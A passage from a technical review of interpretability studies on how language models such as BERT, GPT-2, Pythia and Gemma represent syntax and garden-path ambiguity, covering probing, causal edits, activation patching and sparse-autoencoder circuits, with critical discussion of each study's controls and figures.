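A new probe may still find the property along other directions, so they repeated the step until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common answer. BERT then predicted words from what was left of its last layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. These are the results for blanked-out words, in percent except for the number of directions:

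| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Words correct before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 820 | 71.2 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech | 240 | 84.4 | 57.0 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 35 | 85.5 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| End of a phrase | 52 | 83.2 | 57.7 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

Part of speech and phrase starts were about equally easy to decode, but removing part of speech lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 24 points, while removing phrase starts lowered it by less than one. Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct part of speech back to the model and retrained its output step. Accuracy rose to 66%, which they took as a sign that the removal had been selective. This check is weak, because a missing word's part of speech is a strong hint about the word.

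The experiment is uninformative for dependency links. BERT-base's hidden states have only 768 dimensions, so removing 820 directions left nothing, and random removal did exactly as much damage. Elazar and colleagues still conclude that dependency information is important for word prediction, based on a version of the test in which BERT's input included the word it had to predict. But the difference in that version was small, with 7.1% correct after removing 738 directions and 12.3% after random removal.

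The small effect of deleting phrase boundaries doesn't show that BERT makes no use of phrases either, because the deletion came just before the final prediction, and earlier layers might already have used the information. When Elazar and colleagues deleted it from earlier layers instead, deletions in the middle layers had the largest effect, although the losses stayed small. A deletion in an early layer may also not last, because the method removes only what a linear probe can read, and later layers can rebuild the property from the rest. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with all words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points.

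### Editing toward a parse

Removing a property shows whether a model relies on it, but not whether the model would respond correctly if the property had a different value. In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) therefore edited BERT's hidden states toward one parse or another of the same ambiguous sentence. They measured how far a probe's output was from the chosen parse, then adjusted the hidden states to reduce the difference, leaving the probe unchanged.

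One test used NP/Z sentences such as *When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran*. An adverb like *immediately* fits the blank if *the vet* is the subject of *ran*, and a noun or pronoun like *she* fits if *the vet* is the object of *scratched*. When a three-layer distance probe guided the edits, those toward the subject parse raised the probability of adverbs significantly more than those toward the object parse, at layers 5 to 19 of BERT-large. Edits guided by a depth probe had no consistent effect. In a version of BERT fine-tuned to answer questions, none of the probes produced effective edits, although all of them recovered syntax accurately.

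A later paper, *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022), proposed that such failures may occur because a model encodes the same information twice. Suppose two numbers in a hidden state, x and y, are both −1 for the NP analysis and +1 for the Z analysis. A probe can reach perfect accuracy by reading x alone. An edit guided by this probe changes x from −1 to +1 but leaves y at −1, so if the model's later layers read only y, the prediction stays the same. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the parse.

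BERT seems to store information in this redundant way. Tucker and colleagues estimated that the first half of each hidden state in BERT-base carries 2.2 nats of information about a word's depth, the second half 2.6 and the whole state 2.7. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) If the halves held separate information, the whole would carry 4.8 nats.

Their remedy was dropout on the probe's input, which sets a random share of the numbers in the hidden state to zero at each training step. A probe that reads only x now fails whenever x is missing, so it learns to read y as well, and an edit changes both. With dropout, edits guided by depth probes had clear effects on BERT and also affected the question-answering model. The dropout probes parsed less accurately than the ordinary ones, so the most accurate probe is not always the best one for guiding edits.

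Tucker and colleagues also used edits to correct a model. They asked the question-answering model 288 questions like *The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?* Shifting the hidden states at layer 4 toward the correct parse improved its answers. This resembles Harding's test for misrepresentation, in which correcting a state should improve the output. But the correct parse links *which was green* to *cabinet*, which nearly gives away the answer. The improvement shows that later layers can use syntactic information in this form, but it is weaker evidence that the model's original mistakes came from a wrong parse.

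The outputs of two models fine-tuned for natural language inference never shifted by more than one percentage point, with or without dropout. In every test item, both models labeled the second sentence as following from the first, so the test had little chance of detecting any use of syntax.

### Editing GPT-2's parse states

Eisape and colleagues applied this method to unfinished sentences. Their experiment had five steps:

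1. Run GPT-2 on a beginning such as *Even though the band left the party* and take the hidden states at one layer.
2. Choose a target parse state, with *party* either attached to *left* (NP) or still waiting for a head (Z).
3. Calculate the gradient of the probe's probability for the target, which is the direction in which a small change to the hidden states raises that probability fastest.
4. Move the hidden states a small step in this direction and repeat.
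5. Run the remaining layers on the edited states and compare the surprisal of several endings with their surprisal in the unedited model.

With h for the original hidden states, ĥ for the edited ones and ε for the step size, the update is:

```
ĥ = h + ε ∇_h P(parse | h)
```

An invented probe that reads just two numbers shows one update. Let its probability for the Z analysis be σ(2x − y), and let the state be x = 0, y = 1:

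```
P(Z)     = σ(−1)                   = 0.27
gradient = 0.27 × 0.73 × (2, −1)   = (0.39, −0.20)
new h    = (0, 1) + (0.39, −0.20)  = (0.39, 0.80)      with ε = 1
new P(Z) = σ(2 × 0.39 − 0.80)      = 0.50
```

Each number changes in proportion to its weight in the probe. At the decision that separates the two analyses, the MLP probe takes only the states of *left* and *party* as input, so following the gradient of that decision changes only those two states.

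Eisape and colleagues edited each layer of the smallest GPT-2 and of GPT2-XL in this way, once toward each parse. They trained separate copies of the probes for editing, with dropout of 0.4 on the hidden states, because they found that a high dropout rate improved the results. The reported parsing scores come from copies without that dropout, so they are not for exactly the same probes that changed GPT-2's predictions.

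The table gives the predicted effects on the four kinds of ending and what happened with the MLP probe:

| Ending | Edit toward Z | Edit toward NP | Result with the MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits only Z (*went on*) | More probable | Less probable | As predicted |
| Fits only NP | Less probable | More probable | As predicted |
| Fits both (*that was raging*) | More probable | More probable | Hard to interpret |
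| Fits neither (a period) | No change | No change | Hard to interpret |

The effects on the Z and NP endings were significant at several layers of both models. Edits guided by the geometric and no-stack probes did not change the predictions in the expected way. That doesn't rule out the encodings these two probes assume, since an edit can fail for many other reasons, such as redundancy that 40% dropout did not overcome.

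### The size of the effect

The largest effect came from layer 2 of the smallest GPT-2, where the paper reports that the edit toward Z made the Z ending more probable by "~8 fold (3 nats)". These figures are inconsistent, because a change of 3 nats multiplies a probability by e³, or about 20. The simplest explanation is that the change was 3 bits, which is a factor of 8, and the unit is wrong, but the unit could be right and the conversion wrong. Either way, this effect is the largest across many layers and probes, so a repetition at the same layer would probably find a smaller one.

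Eisape and colleagues list as a limitation that their effects are "small in absolute terms". This is compatible with an eightfold increase at one layer, because the effects at other layers were smaller and an ending whose probability rises from 0.01% to 0.08% is still very unlikely.

We can check whether the factor is consistent with the claim that the edit changed the parse. Let z be the probability of the Z analysis before the edit and z′ its probability afterwards. If nothing else changes, the probability of *went on* grows by the factor z′/z. Since z′ can't exceed 1, z must be at most 1/8 for an eightfold increase and at most 1/20 for a twentyfold one. GPT-2 may well favour the object analysis that strongly, which would also explain why the choice of verb hardly affected the NP ending. If it doesn't, the edit must have made *went on* more probable in some other way too.

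By the same reasoning, the effects should differ in size. If z is 1/20, an edit toward NP can raise the probability of the NP ending by only about 5%, while an edit toward Z could make the NP ending many times less probable. Comparing the sizes of the four effects would test whether a change in the parse alone can account for them.

The other two endings check for side effects. Eisape and colleagues expected *that was raging*, which fits both analyses, to become more probable after either edit, but it is hard to see why. If it is equally likely under the two analyses, shifting probability from one to the other leaves it unchanged. An edit toward GEN could change it, because GEN also covers objects with a modifier still to come, so the edit may make GPT-2 assign more probability to a relative clause. An effect on the period would be more worrying, because neither analysis allows the sentence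 to end there.

### Whether the model uses the edited state

Even if the edit did make *went on* more probable, GPT-2 might not rely on this parse state when nobody edits it.

Many small steps can add up to a large change, and the edited state may be one that no sentence would produce. Tucker and colleagues suspected this in their question-answering experiment, where the improvement shrank when they combined the highest dropout rates with the strongest edits. They had earlier answered a related worry, that their edits resemble adversarial attacks, which alter an input slightly to make a network err. They replied that their edits only move the network between valid readings of an ambiguous sentence. This is a good defence of the parses they chose, but a state can satisfy the probe for a valid parse and still be unlike anything the model normally computes.

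A better reply is that the two edits had opposite effects, one favouring *went on* and the other the NP ending, which general damage to a hidden state should not produce. Replacing a state with one from another sentence, as Chen and Chin did with main verbs, avoids much of the problem because the model really produces the replacement state.

Another objection is that the edit may change information that is only correlated with the parse, which the opposite effects don't rule out. The MLP probe uses the state of *left*, and whether a verb takes an object is among the best clues to the correct action. An edit toward Z may simply make *left* look more like *performed*, or like a verb that never takes an object. GPT-2 would then give a higher probability to *went on*, as it does after such verbs, whether or not it uses a parse to do so. Dropout increases this risk because it trains the probe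 to use everything that helps predict the parse, including mere correlates.

The edit had its largest effect at layer 2, which fits this explanation because a hidden state there still consists largely of information about the word itself. Agarwal and colleagues found that the distance probe usually recovers the most syntax from the middle layers, so the edit worked best well before the layers where trees are easiest to read. The edit could still have worked by changing the parse, since an early edit leaves more layers to act on it, and changing what a verb permits is a normal way to change a parse. Editing only *party* and not *left* would help to decide between the explanations. So would checking that a probe for the verb's properties gives the same output before and after the edit, as Harding's criteria require.

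### Dormant pathways

An intervention can even succeed through a route that the model never uses. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show how, using a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network returns x through the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

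Now take the hidden state for x = 1 and replace its component along the diagonal between the first two units with the component from x = 5:

```
original state:  (1, 0, 1)   output = 2 × 0 + 1 = 1
patched state:   (3, 2, 1)   output = 2 × 2 + 1 = 5
```

The output is exactly what an input of 5 would have produced, although the patch did not touch the unit that normally carries the input. The variation in the first unit activated the second.

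Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in the smallest GPT-2. Their test sentences first mention Mary and John, then continue *John gave a bottle of milk to*, and should end in *Mary*. They searched the activations of one feed-forward network for a direction that carries the order of the names. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47%, yet replacing all of the network's activations increased it by 8%. After they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the network's output, patching reduced the preference by only 13.5%.

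Makelov and colleagues' result applies only partly to Eisape and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2's parse states. A feed-forward network in this model has 3,072 internal activations but returns only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the independent directions in its activations have no effect on its output. Eisape and colleagues instead edited the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely. A direction they found there by the same kind of search reduced the preference by 141%, reversing it on average. The reduction was still 128% after they removed part of the direction in a similar way, and further tests confirmed that the model used this direction.

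A probe is also less likely than a search to find a dormant direction that produces the desired output, because it is trained only on parse labels, not on how directions affect the next word. Still, training may leave random weights on directions along which the state hardly varies in normal text, and a gradient edit will push the state along them.

A random control, which Eisape and colleagues do not report, would show how much such pushes matter. The simplest version would move the same hidden states by the same distance in random directions. A stricter version would guide the edit with a probe trained on an unrelated property or on shuffled parser actions, because these edits would also follow directions along which hidden states vary in real text. If any of these edits affected the Z ending as strongly as the parse edit, the result would provide little evidence about syntax.

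### Directions found by causal search

Researchers can search directly for directions that change a model's output, instead of training a probe on labels and then testing whether its directions matter. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared the two approaches on 29 linguistic tasks, using Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each task consists of pairs of sentence beginnings with different expected next words. For example, *was* should follow *As the criminal slept the woman*, as in the Z analysis, while *for* should follow *As the criminal shot the woman*.

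Every method in the comparison supplies one direction, a, of length 1. The intervention takes the hidden state of a word in one sentence, h_b, and gives it the value along a that the corresponding state in the other sentence, h_s, has:

```
h_b' = h_b + (a · h_s − a · h_b) a
```

The score is the change in the log odds of the other sentence's next word. A score of 0 means the intervention had no effect, and with natural logarithms, a score of 2.3 means it multiplied the odds by ten. Arora and colleagues took the score at the best word position in each layer and averaged these scores over layers.

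Training a linear probe finds a direction that separates two kinds of sentence. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead adjusts the direction until patching along it makes the model produce the other sentence's word. For Pythia-1B, the average scores over all tasks were 10.74 for DAS, 3.66 for the probe and 0.03 for a random direction.

Much of the search's lead comes from how freely it can choose a direction. As a control, Arora and colleagues replaced the correct next words with the unrelated words *dog* and *give*. The search could often find a direction that made the model produce even these words. After they subtracted the control scores, the probe scored 4.24 and the search 3.34. The search also found effects in an untrained model, which is similar to Sutter and colleagues' result about unrestricted maps.

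Four of the tasks concern the NP/Z ambiguity. Their scores for Pythia-1B, before subtracting the control, include a comparison in which Arora and colleagues replaced the word's whole hidden state:

| Difference between the sentences | Search | Probe | Random | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb (*slept* or *shot*) | 5.43 | 2.58 | 0.01 | 2.91 |
| Verb, with a relative clause after *the woman* | 2.65 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 1.54 |
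| Comma after the verb, or none | 21.13 | 3.67 | 0.09 | 4.12 |
| Comma or none, with a relative clause after the noun | 22.09 | 2.33 | 0.06 | 3.20 |

Replacing the whole state gives the word exactly the state it has in the other sentence. If changing a single direction has a much larger effect, it must be creating a combination that neither sentence produces. For the comma without a relative clause, the direction found by the search multiplied the odds by more than a billion, while replacing the whole state multiplied them by about 60. Such a direction is useful for controlling the model but is poor evidence about how the model normally handles a comma.

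In the tasks without a relative clause, patching a single direction that the probe learned from labels had about 90% of the effect of patching the whole state, which makes the probe's scores more believable. Patching random directions had almost no effect, so it is less likely that any edit at all would have changed GPT-2's predictions. This doesn't replace the missing control, because these patches keep the state between values from real sentences, while a gradient edit can move it outside that range.

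With a relative clause in between, as in *the woman who told bad jokes*, both the probe and the whole state had less effect. The drop was steepest for the verb pairs, although the model chose the right word about as often with the clause (72%) as without it (73%). The information may be spread over several words by then. Arora and colleagues also traced how the model comes to predict *any* after *No athlete that loved the ministers has landed*. The effect of the negation moved from *No* to *that*, then *has*, then *landed* in successive layers. An edit limited to the top two words of a parser's stack could miss information that has moved to other words.

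These probes learned to separate sentences with *slept* from sentences with *shot*, not to recover a parse, so their directions may encode only the kind of verb. The comma tasks could test this, because a comma after *shot* forces the Z analysis without changing the verb. If a direction learned from the comma pairs also shifted the model's predictions in the verb pairs, that direction would more plausibly encode the analysis that both sets of pairs share.

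## Features and activation patching in garden-path sentences

Hanna and Mueller also started from a model's output instead of a researcher's labels. They took the model's choice between two possible next words in a garden-path sentence and, without using a treebank, searched its activations for what caused that choice.

They worked mainly with Pythia-70m and repeated the experiments on the much larger Gemma-2-2b. Their materials included 24 beginnings with the NP/Z ambiguity, such as *After the politician signed the bill*, and 24 with the NP/S ambiguity, such as *The guitarist knew the song*. In the NP/S type, *the song* may be the object of *knew* (NP) or the subject of an embedded clause (S), as in *The guitarist knew the song was too long*. So in both types, the last noun is an object under one analysis and a subject under the other. Hanna and Mueller measured the model's preference with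 two tokens:

```
m = P(comma or period) − P(was)
```

A comma after *bill*, or a period after *song*, indicates the object analysis, and *was* indicates the subject analysis. Pythia-70m preferred the object analysis in the NP/Z sentences and the subject analysis in the NP/S sentences. Verbs that permit only one analysis shifted the probabilities toward that analysis. But after *arrived*, which takes no object, the model had almost no preference between the comma and *was*, when it should have clearly preferred *was*.

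Two tokens are a crude measure, especially for NP/S, because a sentence doesn't have to end after the object and can continue in many ways. Aina and Linzen (2021), in *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, avoided this problem by sampling whole continuations. They sampled 100 continuations from the smallest GPT-2 for each of 20 NP/S beginnings and classified them with an automatic parser. On average, 73% had the object analysis. The models differ, but Pythia-70m's apparent preference for the subject analysis may come partly from the choice of tokens.

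### Sparse features and their effects

A single number in a network's activations often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Hanna and Mueller therefore used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large stock:

```
f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)
x̂ = W_d f + b_d
```

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of f is a sparse feature, and its value is how much of the corresponding direction is in the sum. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction x̂ and penalises active features, so most features are zero for any given word. Each autoencoder for Pythia-70m has 32,768 features and reconstructs vectors of 512 numbers. To interpret a feature, a person reads the passages that activate it most.

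The indirect effect of a feature is the change in m when an experimenter sets the feature to zero and runs the rest of the model. Testing every feature separately would take too many runs. A cheaper estimate multiplies the feature's value a by the slope of m at that value, and one backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all features:

```
effect ≈ a × ∂m/∂a
```

This estimate is exact only if m changes at a constant rate. Suppose m is zero until a reaches 1 and then rises by one for each further unit. At a = 2, the true effect is 1, but the slope is 1, so the estimate is 2 × 1 = 2. Hanna and Mueller averaged the slope over ten values between zero and a. In this example, the slope is 0 at half of them and 1 at the other half, so the average is 0.5 and the estimate is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct.

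### The circuits

Hanna and Mueller kept only the features with an estimated effect above 0.1 in either direction, which left 65 for NP/Z and 155 for NP/S. Each set of features, together with the links between them, is called a circuit. They later tested some of the features by intervention, but not the links.

To measure how much of the model's behaviour a circuit explains, they calculated its faithfulness:

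```
F = average over sentences of  (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty)
```

Here m_model comes from the full model, m_circuit from a run with all features outside the circuit set to zero, and m_empty from a run with every feature set to zero. For this test, m is a difference in logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities), and the features in the embeddings and the first layer count as part of the circuit. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's preference.

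The NP/S circuit had a faithfulness score of 0.20, meaning it accounts for about a fifth of the preference, similar to earlier circuits for subject-verb agreement. The NP/Z circuit scored 3.48, far above the ideal of 1. Hanna and Mueller think it lacks many features that favour the object analysis and would offset the others. When they lowered the threshold, faithfulness slowly approached 1, but this took many hundreds of features, too many to annotate by hand.

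Averaging ratios can also produce a high value. Suppose the full model shifts m by 1.0 in one sentence and 0.1 in another, and the circuit shifts it by 0.5 and 0.65. The ratios are 0.5 and 6.5, which average 3.5, although the total shifts are almost equal (1.1 and 1.15). With only 24 sentences, a few small denominators could strongly affect the average. Whatever the cause, neither circuit fully explains how the model handles these sentences. Hanna and Mueller acknowledge this and base their conclusions on the most influential features.

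Four of these features show the range:

| Layer and number | Most active on | Analysis it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0/8234 | The word *the* | Neither |
| 3/835 | Subjects of embedded clauses | Subject |
| 4/8505 | Objects and nouns after prepositions | Object |
| 4/14907 | Words that could end a subordinate clause | Object if active at *bill*, subject if active at *signed* |

Features like the last three occur mostly in the upper layers. They respond to a grammatical role across many different words, as a representation of structure should. But the great majority of features in the circuits detect a single word. Some of them favour one analysis for no apparent reason, and others respond to nearly all text or seemingly at random.

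Hanna and Mueller conclude that the model combines syntax with spurious cues. The word detectors are weak evidence that it uses spurious cues, because even a perfect parser has to know which words it is reading. If an experimenter removes the feature for *the*, the later layers receive different input, and their output may change even if they parse correctly.

### Switching the preferred analysis

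Hanna and Mueller then set some of the syntactic features by hand. In the NP/Z sentences, they set the subject features to 2.0 and the object features to 0 at *bill*. They also set the end-of-clause features to 2.0 at *signed* and to 0 at *bill*, as if the clause ended at the verb. *Was* then became more probable than the comma. The opposite changes in the NP/S sentences made the period more probable than *was*. Changing the same number of random features had no such effect.

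They had selected these features for their effect on m, so it is not surprising that changing them altered m. The new finding is that the direction of the change could be correctly predicted from the labels, which came from reading other text. But 2.0 is at least about five times the features' average value in these sentences, so the edited states may be unlike any that normally occur.

A larger replication gave the same result on 7,952 NP/Z and 7,948 NP/S sentences from the SAP benchmark, a collection of garden-path sentences with human reading times. However, the data may list the same few sentences many times, which would leave fewer independent examples than these counts suggest. Timkey and colleagues describe the benchmark as data from 2,000 readers, which works out to almost exactly four NP/Z sentences per reader, and a later study took only 24 NP/Z items from it.

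In Gemma-2-2b, the NP/Z circuit had 182 features and a faithfulness of only 0.23, and the NP/S circuit had 179 features and a faithfulness of only 0.07. Setting features by hand again reversed the preferences. But in the NP/S sentences, the probability of *was* fell to about one in a billion, and the probability of the period rose only to 0.4%. Most of the probability after the edit was therefore on other words, which suggests that the edit changed more than the syntactic analysis.

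### One analysis or several

A language model could commit to the more likely analysis at *bill* or keep both the object and subject analyses open. Hanna and Mueller counted how many of the interpretable features for each analysis were active in the ambiguous sentences. In both sentence types, more than half of the features for each analysis were active on average. At least some sentences must therefore activate features for both, because the two averages could add up to at most 100% if every sentence activated features for only one.

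Aina and Linzen's sampled continuations are behavioural evidence for the same conclusion. GPT-2 is deterministic until it samples the next word, so all 100 continuations of a beginning start from the same hidden states. If some continuations make the noun an object and others make it a subject, those states leave both analyses open. This was common for NP/S sentences, where 27% of continuations had the subject analysis, though the share varied widely between sentences. For NP/Z sentences, only 3% did. When the beginning included the disambiguating word or a comma after the verb, nearly all continuations had the right analysis.

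The 3% also helps to interpret Eisape and colleagues' edits to the smallest GPT-2. It is below both limits (1/8 and 1/20) under which a change of parse alone could explain their largest effect, although the two studies used different sentences.

A model can leave two continuations open without representing two complete parses. A state that makes *was* somewhat likely and a comma very likely would produce the same samples. The active features are better evidence because they respond to grammatical roles in other text, but they cover only parts of a parse, such as whether a noun is a subject. Timkey and colleagues cite both studies as evidence for several parses but still describe the number of parses in language models as poorly understood.

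### The action probe and the model's features

Hanna and Mueller also applied their MLP action probes to the verb and last noun of each sentence beginning, at every layer of Pythia-70m. The probes favoured a link in NP/Z sentences and GEN in NP/S sentences. They gave both actions a moderate probability at every layer except the last, where they parsed poorly.

Hanna and Mueller take this as further evidence that the model keeps both analyses, but GEN also applies to an object whose modifier is still to come, as in *knew the song that she wrote*. The preference for GEN in NP/S sentences therefore doesn't show that the subject analysis was stronger than the object analysis.

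The probes also gave both actions some probability in unambiguous sentences. A possible modifier can justify this after *rejected* but not after *arrived*, which takes no object, yet the probes did worst on the sentences with *arrived*. Pythia-70m may be part of the problem, since it didn't clearly prefer *was* after *arrived* either. Hanna and Mueller point out that writers normally put a comma after such a verb. But if the probes give probability to an impossible analysis, it is poor evidence of the model's uncertainty that they give probability to both analyses in ambiguous sentences.

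Hanna and Mueller's paper is also inconsistent about the action labels. One sentence in the appendix assigns LEFT-ARC, their name for the link from verb to object, to the subject analysis, while the captions assign it to the object analysis. The captions must be right, because LEFT-ARC was the more probable action after verbs like *rejected*. The mix-up doesn't affect the results.

The most useful part of the experiment compares the probe with the circuit. Hanna and Mueller replaced m with the difference between the probe's probabilities for the link and for GEN, and used the same method to rank features by their effect on this difference. In each layer, they took as many of the top-ranked features as the circuit has in that layer and calculated what share of them were also in the circuit. That share was 0.6 to 0.8 in the embeddings and 0.35 to 0.45 in layers 3 and 4, where many of the syntactic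 features are.

Hanna and Mueller compare these figures with a chance level near zero. That is correct for lists drawn from all 32,768 features, but features that are inactive in these sentences have an estimated effect of zero and can't get into either list. Suppose 20 of a layer's features are in the circuit and 100 are active in these sentences. Two random lists of 20 active features would overlap by 20% on average, or by 40% if only 50 features were active. So the baseline should be the overlap between random lists of active features.

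Even with this caveat, the comparison tests whether the probe relies on the same features as the model, which probe accuracy can't show. A good share of the features that influence the model's choice between the comma and *was* also influence the probe, although the probe was trained only on treebank labels. But more than half of the circuit features in layers 3 and 4 were not among the probe's top features, so the probe is at best a partial guide to what the model uses.

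### Questions about the finished sentence

People often hold on to their first analysis even once a garden-path sentence has ended. After reading *The boy fed the chicken smiled*, many say yes when asked whether the boy fed the chicken. Hanna and Mueller asked Gemma-2-2b questions like this to test whether it revises its analysis. (Pythia-70m gave the same answer to every question.) They distinguished two kinds of revision. In repair, the model's later computation relies on the syntactic features from the first pass. In reanalysis, it ignores those features and may compute new ones.

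Gemma answered 83.3% of the NP/S questions and 70.9% of the NP/Z questions correctly. But the circuits for answering shared almost no features with the circuits for predicting the next word (0% of the combined set for NP/S and 0.2% for NP/Z). Switching the syntactic features on or off had little effect on the answers. Removing the NP/Z features that favour the object analysis raised accuracy on NP/Z questions from 70.9% to 72.9%, or one more correct answer out of 48.

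The features with the largest effect on the answers promoted *Yes* or *No*. Some were most active on phrases like *Of course*. Hanna and Mueller conclude that Gemma neither repaired its analysis nor built a new one with syntactic features. The method favours this outcome because m was now the difference between the probabilities of *Yes* and *No*. Features that promote one of these words affect m directly, while a syntactic feature that acts through many intermediate steps could easily fall below the threshold.

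Sparse autoencoders may also miss part of the structure. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) note that the training objective treats a model's features at one word as independent of those at earlier words, although context explains up to 80% of the variance in a hidden state. They developed an alternative that first predicts each state from earlier ones and then describes the remainder with sparse features. On garden-path sentences like *The old man the boat*, grouping words by the similarity of their ordinary sparse features in Gemma-2-2b produced the misleading parse, in which *man* is a noun, while grouping them by the predicted part produced the correct parse.

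The alternative method includes a trained attention step, which could contribute some of this structure itself, as a powerful probe could. Grouping words by similarity also doesn't show what information the model uses. But the result is a reason not to treat missing sparse features as evidence that the model lacks syntactic structure.

### What an abandoned analysis leaves behind

Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, studied revision without looking for individual features, by testing whether a garden-path sentence influences the sentence after it. In *While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods*, a reader first takes *the deer* as the object of *hunted* and has to give up that analysis at *ran*. People complete a fragment like *While the nurse washed* with an object slightly more often after reading such a sentence (33.6%) than after reading a version with a comma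 (29.1%).

Ding measured the same tendency in language models by comparing two strings that differ only in a comma, each following the garden-path sentence:

```
L = log P(While the nurse washed the baby,) − log P(While the nurse washed, the baby)
```

A higher L means a stronger preference for making *the baby* an object. A model might also omit the second comma just because the first sentence had none, or be influenced by the verb *hunted*. To remove both effects, Ding used four versions of the first sentence. With invented values of L:

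| First sentence | L |
|---|---|
| *While the man hunted the deer ran ...* | 2.0 |
| *While the man hunted, the deer ran ...* | 1.0 |
| *While the man slept the deer ran ...* | 1.1 |
| *While the man slept, the deer ran ...* | 0.8 |

Omitting the comma raises L by 1.0 with *hunted* but by only 0.3 with *slept*, which can't take an object. Ding calls this difference of 0.7 the residue of the abandoned analysis.

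Ding tested 24 open models with between 124 million and 70 billion parameters, 22 of them on the main set of sentences. On that set, the residue was positive in every model and averaged 0.72 nats, which doubles the odds of an object, though it was only 0.16 nats in the smallest GPT-2. The average is 76% of the effect of a sentence in which the noun is the object (*While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods*). The residue also appeared on held-out sentences, with a median of 0.36 nats, and in text that the models generated.

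Further controls reduce the part of the residue that the abandoned analysis can explain. The first sentence had much less effect when *the deer* was replaced with *they*, which can't be an object. Ding estimates that about two thirds of the residue requires a noun phrase that could be an object. Ding also tested whether the words *hunted the deer* have an effect merely because they are adjacent, using *While the man was hunted the deer ran*, where *the deer* can't be the object. This passive version produced a median of 12% of the residue, but 45% in Llama-3.1-70B and over half in two Qwen models. In these three models, much of the effect may come from the word sequence rather than an analysis of the whole sentence.

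The garden-path sentence also had an effect in the other direction. The more surprising *ran* was in the first sentence, the less strongly the model predicted an object in a second garden-path sentence, as measured by the surprisal of *cried* in *While the nurse washed the baby cried*. Ding found this relation in 21 of 22 models and calls it adaptation toward the resolved structure. The residue, by contrast, was larger the more strongly the model had predicted an object after *hunted*. A model can thus keep traces of both analyses after the sentence ends.

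### Where later words find the residue

The hidden states of *the deer* are the same whether or not *ran* follows, but the states of *ran into the woods* can reflect the disambiguation. Words in the next sentence can attend to both sets of states, so Ding used activation patching to find out which set carries the residue. At every layer, Ding replaced the states of *the deer* with those from the version with a comma, where *the deer* is already a subject, and recomputed the rest of the sentence. Ding then let the next sentence attend to either the replaced states of *the deer* or the recomputed states of *ran into the woods*, with the original states everywhere else.

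| Model | Residue (nats) | Share left after replacing *the deer* | Share left after replacing the main clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.09 | 0.28 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.61 | 0.01 | 1.94 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.52 | 0.01 | 1.89 |

In all nine models that Ding patched, replacing *the deer* removed more of the residue than replacing the main clause. In the two largest, it removed almost all of the residue, though about a fifth could remain given the uncertainty. Replacing the main clause nearly doubled the residue in these two models, as one would expect if those states normally reduce it. The surprisal measure separates the two sets of states even more clearly, because in all nine models replacing *the deer* weakened the expectation of an object, while replacing the main clause strengthened it.

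Damage from patching can't easily explain this. When the replacement states came from the same garden-path sentence after an unrelated opening sentence, so that *the deer* was still an object, 70 to 111% of the residue remained. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B, replacing the states of *the deer* only in the upper half of the network had no effect, so later words must get the information from the lower half.

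Ding then trained a linear probe to tell object from subject noun phrases, using only examples without a comma. The probe classified noun phrases after a comma with 96 to 99% accuracy in all seven models. Ding also shifted the states of *the deer* toward the subject class, along the direction between the two classes' averages. This removed more of the residue than shifts in random directions in only three of the seven models. Replacing the whole state worked better in six.

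A probe can decode the grammatical role almost perfectly from a single direction, and the whole states clearly affect later predictions. But changing that direction was often no better than a random edit. Ding concludes that the role occupies more than one direction. The random edits left only 42 to 83% of the residue, so even a large effect from a probe-guided edit means little without random edits for comparison.

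In another of Ding's experiments, sentences meant to strengthen the object analysis in advance didn't reliably do so, so the experiment was uninformative. Ding also chose the four-way comparison after seeing results from two models, though the held-out sentences later confirmed the residue. The models' wrong answers to questions like *Did the man hunt the deer?* were not positively related to the size of the residue. This fits Hanna and Mueller's finding that Gemma uses different features to answer questions than to predict words.

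### How fixed states can support a changing parse

Eisape and colleagues suggested that earlier states allow both analyses until a word like *went* resolves the ambiguity. Ding's results suggest that the old analysis remains available even after that. After *ran*, the context still contains the earlier states of *the deer* with the object role, along with newer states that reflect the correction. Later words may draw on either, so there may be no single state that contains the model's current parse.

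This could explain an error that Aina and Linzen found. When they gave GPT-2 an NP/Z beginning with its disambiguating word, 25% of the continuations mixed the two analyses, as in *As the couple danced the tango began, the paparazzi swooned*. The ending treats *danced the tango* as the first clause, although *the tango* is already the subject of *began*. A recurrent network made the same error in 8% of its continuations. With a comma after *danced*, only 0.01% of continuations across the two models had this form. Attention to the old states of *the tango* might produce this error, but it can't be the only cause, because the recurrent network carries a single running state forward and can't look back.

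Ding's patching experiments measured effects on the next sentence, where reusing a recent structure can help even if the model has fully corrected its analysis. They don't show which states the model relies on while finishing the garden-path sentence. To find out, one could replace the states of *the tango* after GPT-2 has processed *began* and check whether the mixed endings become less common.
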